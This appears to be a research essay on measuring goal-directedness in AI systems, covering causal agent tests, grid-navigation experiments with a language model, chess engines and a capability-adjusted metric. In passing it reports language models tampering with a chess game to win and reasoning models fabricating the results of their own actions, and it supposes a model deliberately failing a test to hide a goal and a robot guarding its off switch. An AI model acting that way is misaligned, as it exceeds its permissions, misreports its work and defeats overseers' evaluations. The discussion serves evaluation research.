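Someone who has only seen a language model play chess by the rules cannot tell whether it would tamper with the game if it could. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculated how little past behaviour establishes about choices in new settings, even when the observer knows the system's goal.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Its goal is for as many patients as possible to recover, and it knows from experience how often each treatment works. Blood pressure also affects recovery, and 40% of patients have a healthy level. Half of these patients recover with treatment A, and all of them recover with treatment B. Then a new drug gives every patient healthy blood pressure. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond to either treatment in that condition, so the recovery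 rates could lie anywhere in a wide range:

| Treatment | Share of all patients known to recover with healthy blood pressure | Possible recovery rate with the new drug |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% to 80% |
| B | 40% | 40% to 100% |

An AI that expects 20% of patients to recover with A and 80% with B fits everything the observer has seen. So does one that expects 80% with A and 40% with B. The first would choose B and the second A.

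If the observer knows that something about the patients has changed but not how, no amount of past behaviour can rule out either choice. Uncertainty about the goal also makes prediction harder. Suppose the AI has its own criterion for recovery, which agrees with the official measure in at least 90% of the cases where that measure shows a recovery. B's advantage by the AI's criterion could then be anywhere from −0.64 to +0.82, instead of −0.4 to +0.8. If nothing is known about how the criterion relates to the official measure, the range is −1 to +1.

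The range narrows if the observer also knows how the system behaves after someone deliberately changes something, so experiments are more informative than longer observation. A researcher can change the effects of the system's actions, the value of an outcome, or the goal represented inside the system, or can add a new way to reach the outcome.

### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent if it would act differently were its actions to affect the world differently, provided it has some way to learn of the change. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit meets this definition, because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

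They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse tries to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so 25% of the time it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left 10% of the time.

Three ordinary variables describe a single trial: the direction the mouse chooses, the square where it ends up, and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a *mechanism variable*, which describes the rule that sets it. These are the mouse's decision rule for the direction, how slippery the ice is for the final square, and how often the cheese is on each side for getting the cheese. The test is to change one of the other two mechanisms and see whether the decision rule changes in response.

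| Chance of going the intended way | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if the mouse heads right | Chance of cheese if it heads left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |

A mouse that wants cheese will switch to heading left in the second and third cases, after enough trials to learn about the change. A clockwork mouse that always heads right does equally well in the first case but never switches.

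The method can also separate ends from means. Suppose the mouse now gets cheese with the same probability wherever it ends up. If it stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. In principle, the same test could identify an instrumental subgoal. If Omohundro's chess robot guards its off switch only to win games, it should stop guarding it once a copy is ready to play its remaining games just as well, provided the copy's wins count as much as its own.

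Whether a system counts as an agent depends on what we include in it. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an ordinary thermostat will keep working as before, so it is not an agent. A thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues similarly say that a policy trained by reinforcement learning generally isn't an agent once training ends, because it no longer adapts, but the training process is.

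The result of the test also depends on which variables the researcher includes in the diagram. In one common training method, a component called the critic predicts the reward for each action, and another called the actor chooses actions based on those predictions. Kenton and colleagues identify two agents here, with different goals. A diagram that treats the actor as a mere mechanism would wrongly suggest that the system isn't trying to influence its surroundings. A coarser diagram that leaves out the critic shows a single agent that is trying to influence them. The test can also merge agents that share a goal. For example, it would presumably treat a player and a human adviser as one agent if both want only that player to win.

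### A language model and a useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Arghal and colleagues, includes an experiment similar to the one with the mouse. The researchers gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid that showed the model's position, the walls and a goal square. The model chose one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes. The model made ten attempts at each of 300 grids, and each attempt was limited to one and a half times the number of steps in the shortest route.

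The model usually moved towards the goal, but less reliably on harder grids. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of its steps were on a shortest route, compared with 78.7% on the largest. The figure was 100% on open floors and 66.6% in mazes.

Arghal and colleagues then changed the grids without changing their difficulty, by rotating them 90 degrees, reflecting them, exchanging rows with columns, or swapping the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to any measure of performance. This is good evidence against a simple directional habit like the CoinRun program's, which had learned to go right and would do badly on mirrored levels.

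In another set of grids, a locked door blocked the way to the goal and the model had to fetch a key first. It reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the key no longer did anything, but the model still collected it in 17% of runs. Some of these pickups may have been accidental, since the model collected the key just by entering its square. But 75% of the model's wasted steps were towards the key, which suggests some attraction to it.

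By Kenton and colleagues' test, the model valued the key mainly as a means, because it usually ignored the key when it had no use. The remaining attraction could mean that the model also valued the key slightly for its own sake. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes interferes with the goal in its instructions. In a third kind of grid, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. This is weaker evidence of distraction, because collecting the key did not make the route longer.

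The researchers also used probes inside the model to reconstruct its map of the grid. The best probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their real positions, but it was much worse at locating walls. On average, 57.9% of the steps that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the reconstructed map. The model may therefore make a mistaken step because its map is wrong, not because it isn't pursuing the goal.

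That figure should be read with some caution. On an open floor, two of the four possible steps often lead towards the goal, so a random step would fit even an inaccurate map quite often. Also, about 87% of the model's steps fitted the real grid, compared with 82.5% for the reconstructed map, so the model must have had information that the reconstruction missed.

Another probe was used to predict the model's next ten steps. Before the model reasoned about its move, the probe predicted the first step correctly 41.5% of the time and all of the first five steps in 7.3% of runs, compared with 0.1% by guessing. After the reasoning, its accuracy rose to 66.5% for the next step but fell for five or more steps. The map was also harder to recover by then. So the model seems to represent a rough plan at first and then concentrate on its next action.

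### Changing what an outcome is worth

To run the equivalent of the devaluation test on rats, a researcher can change what counts as a good result for a chess program and see whether its very next move changes or whether its moves change only after retraining.

Suppose a tournament rule makes a draw as bad as a loss. The full Leela engine forecasts wins, draws and losses separately, so it can apply the new value of a draw to every position it searches and may immediately choose a sharper move. Its forecasts would still be somewhat inaccurate, because they come from games in which a draw was better than a loss for both sides.

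Leela's policy has no place to enter the value of a draw. It will play the same moves until someone retrains it.

Chess variants allow a similar test for networks that play without search. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes tests on four kinds of unfamiliar board, including one from a variant called Horde. White has only pawns in Horde, so Black must win by capturing them all instead of by checkmate. The tests distinguish *rule extrapolation*, making legal moves in an unfamiliar setting, from *strategy adaptation*, changing one's approach when the usual one no longer works well.

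Playing Black well in Horde would be only weak evidence that a network had adopted a new goal, because capturing pawns is usually good in ordinary chess too. A variant in which players try to lose all their pieces would be a better test. But the network would need some indication of which game it was playing, because otherwise a failure would show only that it lacked this information.

### Changing the goal inside the system

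Retargeting is a stronger test of whether a system has a separate representation of its goal. If a researcher changes that representation, the system should pursue the new goal about as skilfully as it pursued the old one. Editing the maze network's activity could send it to a different square, but the edit may have changed the network's representation of the cheese's location rather than its goal.

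Language models are easy to retarget by changing their instructions but harder to retarget by changing their internal activity. Arghal and colleagues tried to change the internal activity with activation patching, replacing the model's activity on one grid with its activity on another in which the model or the goal was on a different square. This affected the model's choice only when they patched every layer at once, either at the words describing the grid or just before the answer. Patching so much activity shows that the information matters but gives little evidence of where a goal might be stored.

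Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, compared changes to the same model's internal activity with changes to its written reasoning. Adding a sentence that recommended the model's second choice almost always made the model switch to it, unless the model was already very confident. Even when the model gave its eventual action a probability of 95% or more, it switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed its choice only 9.6% of the time.

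They then tried to steer the model towards a particular action by adding a pattern associated with that action to the model's activity during roughly the last dozen words of its reasoning. This produced the intended action 3.6% of the time, no more often than adding a random pattern of the same size. Replacing all the activity in that stretch with activity from another decision worked 20.8% of the time, even at the best layer.

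The experiments changed one action at a time, so neither result amounts to retargeting. A driver who turns left on a passenger's advice still has the same destination. A better test would change the model's internal representation of the destination once and then check whether the model could reach the new destination, including around walls it had not met on the old route. Okcu and colleagues also warn that their failed edits don't rule out that the model uses the activity they changed, since another kind of edit might have worked.

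### Obstacles and new means

A system that pursues an outcome should keep going when its usual route fails, and use a better route if one appears. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) asked several language models to each build a tower from 15 simulated blocks, and made the tower fall when it reached a certain height. The model could then give up or start again. Except for Google's Gemini models, the models that built the highest towers were also the most goal-directed on the study's main measure.

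A system can also persist out of habit. Weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same action, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that counting repetitions doesn't distinguish this from deliberate effort.

Taking a route that training never rewarded is better evidence of a goal, because habit can't explain it. Suppose a programmer changes a chess engine's rules so that rooks can jump over a single pawn. The engine's search will include the new moves immediately, and if one gives checkmate, the engine will find it. Leela's policy was trained on games without such moves, so it probably wouldn't choose them.

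It is hard to be sure that a language model's route to a goal is new. The models that tampered with a chess game to avoid losing had been told to win, so the tampering fits a goal of winning. But their training included vast amounts of text about computers and may also have rewarded shortcuts in other tasks. Researchers could check by giving a model the same access to the game and telling it to lose. If it changed the position in its opponent's favour, the instructed goal would be guiding the tampering. A habit from training would be more likely if it still changed the position in its own favour.

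### When inability looks like indifference

A mouse may keep going to the right after the cheese has moved because it doesn't want cheese, but it may also have failed to notice the change, be unable to change direction on the ice, or prefer the warmth of the right-hand square. Many measures of goal-directedness, including MEG, can't distinguish a system that doesn't want to pursue a goal from one that is unable to, because they depend only on how well the system's behaviour serves the goal.

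The main aim of Everitt and colleagues was to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

**GD = (E[R] − E[R<sub>0</sub>]) / (E[R*] − E[R<sub>0</sub>])**

where

- R is the system's score on a task, such as the height of a tower;
- R<sub>0</sub> is the score from choosing at random;
- R* is the score the system would get if it made full use of its abilities;
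- E averages over many attempts.

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, so a tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm. Suppose the model would average 17 cm if it measured the blocks as well as it could, but its towers actually average 16.5 cm. Its score is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. A less capable model that could average at most 16 cm, and does, scores 1.

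To estimate R*, the researchers first tested each ability separately. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a typical error of 10%. They asked the model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded the errors in its estimates. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the tower, each time adding some of these recorded errors to the real heights and choosing the two blocks that seemed tallest.

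There were four main tasks:

- *Information gathering*: measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower.
- *Cognitive effort*: given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- *Plan and execute*: also build the two towers, when a fifth of actions go wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt.
- *Combined*: do all this without being given the heights.

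Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They used three, four and five blocks, with 30 attempts at each setting. Most models did not fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, with scores too close to 1 to rule out full use.

Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. The length of the conversation did not explain the drop. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building specified towers, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan the towers. They therefore received lower goal-directedness scores,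 even though they were better at building.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is some evidence that the measure captures a stable property. But all eight are now well behind the leading models, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The researchers also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these often made up the results of their own actions.

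Everitt and colleagues also varied how much the result seemed to matter, which is a rough change-of-worth test. They told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. Without any retraining, the first prompt improved its towers and the second made them worse, particularly with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

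The method assumes that a model uses more of its ability on a short, simple task than on a long one. If it also underuses its ability on the short tasks, R* will be too low and its goal-directedness will look too high. The measure also covers only the goal in the instructions. Developers often train models to be brief, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing brevity rather than lacking goals. The goals that matter for safety are more likely to be ones that nobody put in the instructions, and a low score does not rule those out.

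Rajcic and Søgaard accept that taking ability into account could in theory deal with their example of a stone that craves cheese. In the formula, a stone's best possible score equals its random score, so GD is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The measure therefore can't be used to determine what the stone wants, which seems right.

A system may also have the information it needs and fail to act on it. Okcu and colleagues divide the loss from a bad action into two parts. Suppose an agent is 60% sure that the goal is to its left and 40% sure that it is to its right, and reaching it is worth 1. Going left has an expected value of 0.6 and going right 0.4, so if the agent goes right, it loses 0.2 by acting against its own belief. This loss is the *belief-action gap*. If the agent had known where the goal was, it could have expected 1, so the remaining 0.4 of the loss comes from missing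 information.

In 3,194 decisions by GPT-OSS-20B, the average belief-action gap was 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The part due to missing information rose from 0.214 to 0.314. Reasoning seemed to bring the model's actions closer to its beliefs without making the beliefs more precise. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way but still walked into it.

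The averages are less reliable than those three cases. To calculate them, the researchers had to use the model's actions to infer how much it valued each position. Their estimates predicted only 29.2% of new actions before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four actions. A large gap could therefore mean that the model acted against its preferences or that the researchers got its preferences wrong.

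Arghal and colleagues also mention that a system with a hidden goal might deliberately fail a test because failing serves that goal. A chess engine can't do this, since it has no model of being tested, but a language model might. Its deliberate failure would then be evidence of a goal that the test was not designed to detect.

### Three systems compared

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds that researchers still have no standard definition of an agent, so it matters which account of agency each test supports. The table applies the four tests to a full chess engine, to Leela's policy without search, and to a language model that can take actions. It marks each result as observed or as inferred from the system's design.

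| Test | Full chess engine | Leela's policy alone | Language model agent | Account that a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change what actions do | Adapts at once if someone updates its rules (inferred) | Does not adapt without retraining (inferred) | Mostly stops collecting a key that has no use (observed) | Kenton and colleagues' causal definition |
| Change what an outcome is worth | Adapts at once, but with outdated forecasts (inferred) | Does not adapt without retraining (inferred) | Tries harder or less hard when told how much the result matters (observed) | Dickinson's account of goal-directed action |
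| Change the goal inside | Pursues the new goal with some loss of skill (observed in part, in WorstFish) | Unknown, because nobody has found a goal to change | Small edits to its activity rarely redirect even single actions (observed) | An explicit objective, as Hubinger and colleagues require |
| Offer a new means | Uses new chess moves but nothing outside chess (inferred) | Probably ignores new moves (inferred) | Sometimes tampers with a game to win (observed) | Soares's "wanting", and flexibility in Ngo's list |

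The full engine should do well on every test that stays within chess. Its search works out the results of actions afresh and compares them by a standard that a programmer can change, so it fits all four accounts in the last column to some extent. WorstFish is the best observed case of such a change, but the retargeting is only partial because its search still assumes ordinary play after the next move. The engine doesn't use anything outside chess, clearly because it is unable to.

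Leela's policy should fail the first two tests, mainly because it has no input for new rules or new values. A person who was never told about a rule change would fail too. But the forgotten puzzles are direct evidence that what the network represents as valuable does not control the policy's moves. The expected failures fit Kenton and colleagues' view that the training process is the agent and the finished policy is not. They do not count against Dennett's early view, which requires only that "it is trying to win" predicts the policy's moves in ordinary games.

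The language model's results are the most mixed. It responds to changes in its instructions without retraining, which neither of the chess systems can do, and it can pursue a goal in the widest range of ways. But it is distracted by a useless key, and attempts to change its goal by editing its internals have not worked. This looks like Carlsmith's messy goal-directedness. But the column combines results from several models, so it doesn't describe any one of them. A researcher could fix this by running all four tests on the same model with the same task, after checking that it has the abilities each test requires.

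Some accounts of agency don't depend on any of these results. Barandiaran and colleagues' account depends on where a system's norms come from, and Butlin's depends on how the system learned. A researcher can't determine either by moving the cheese in the maze.
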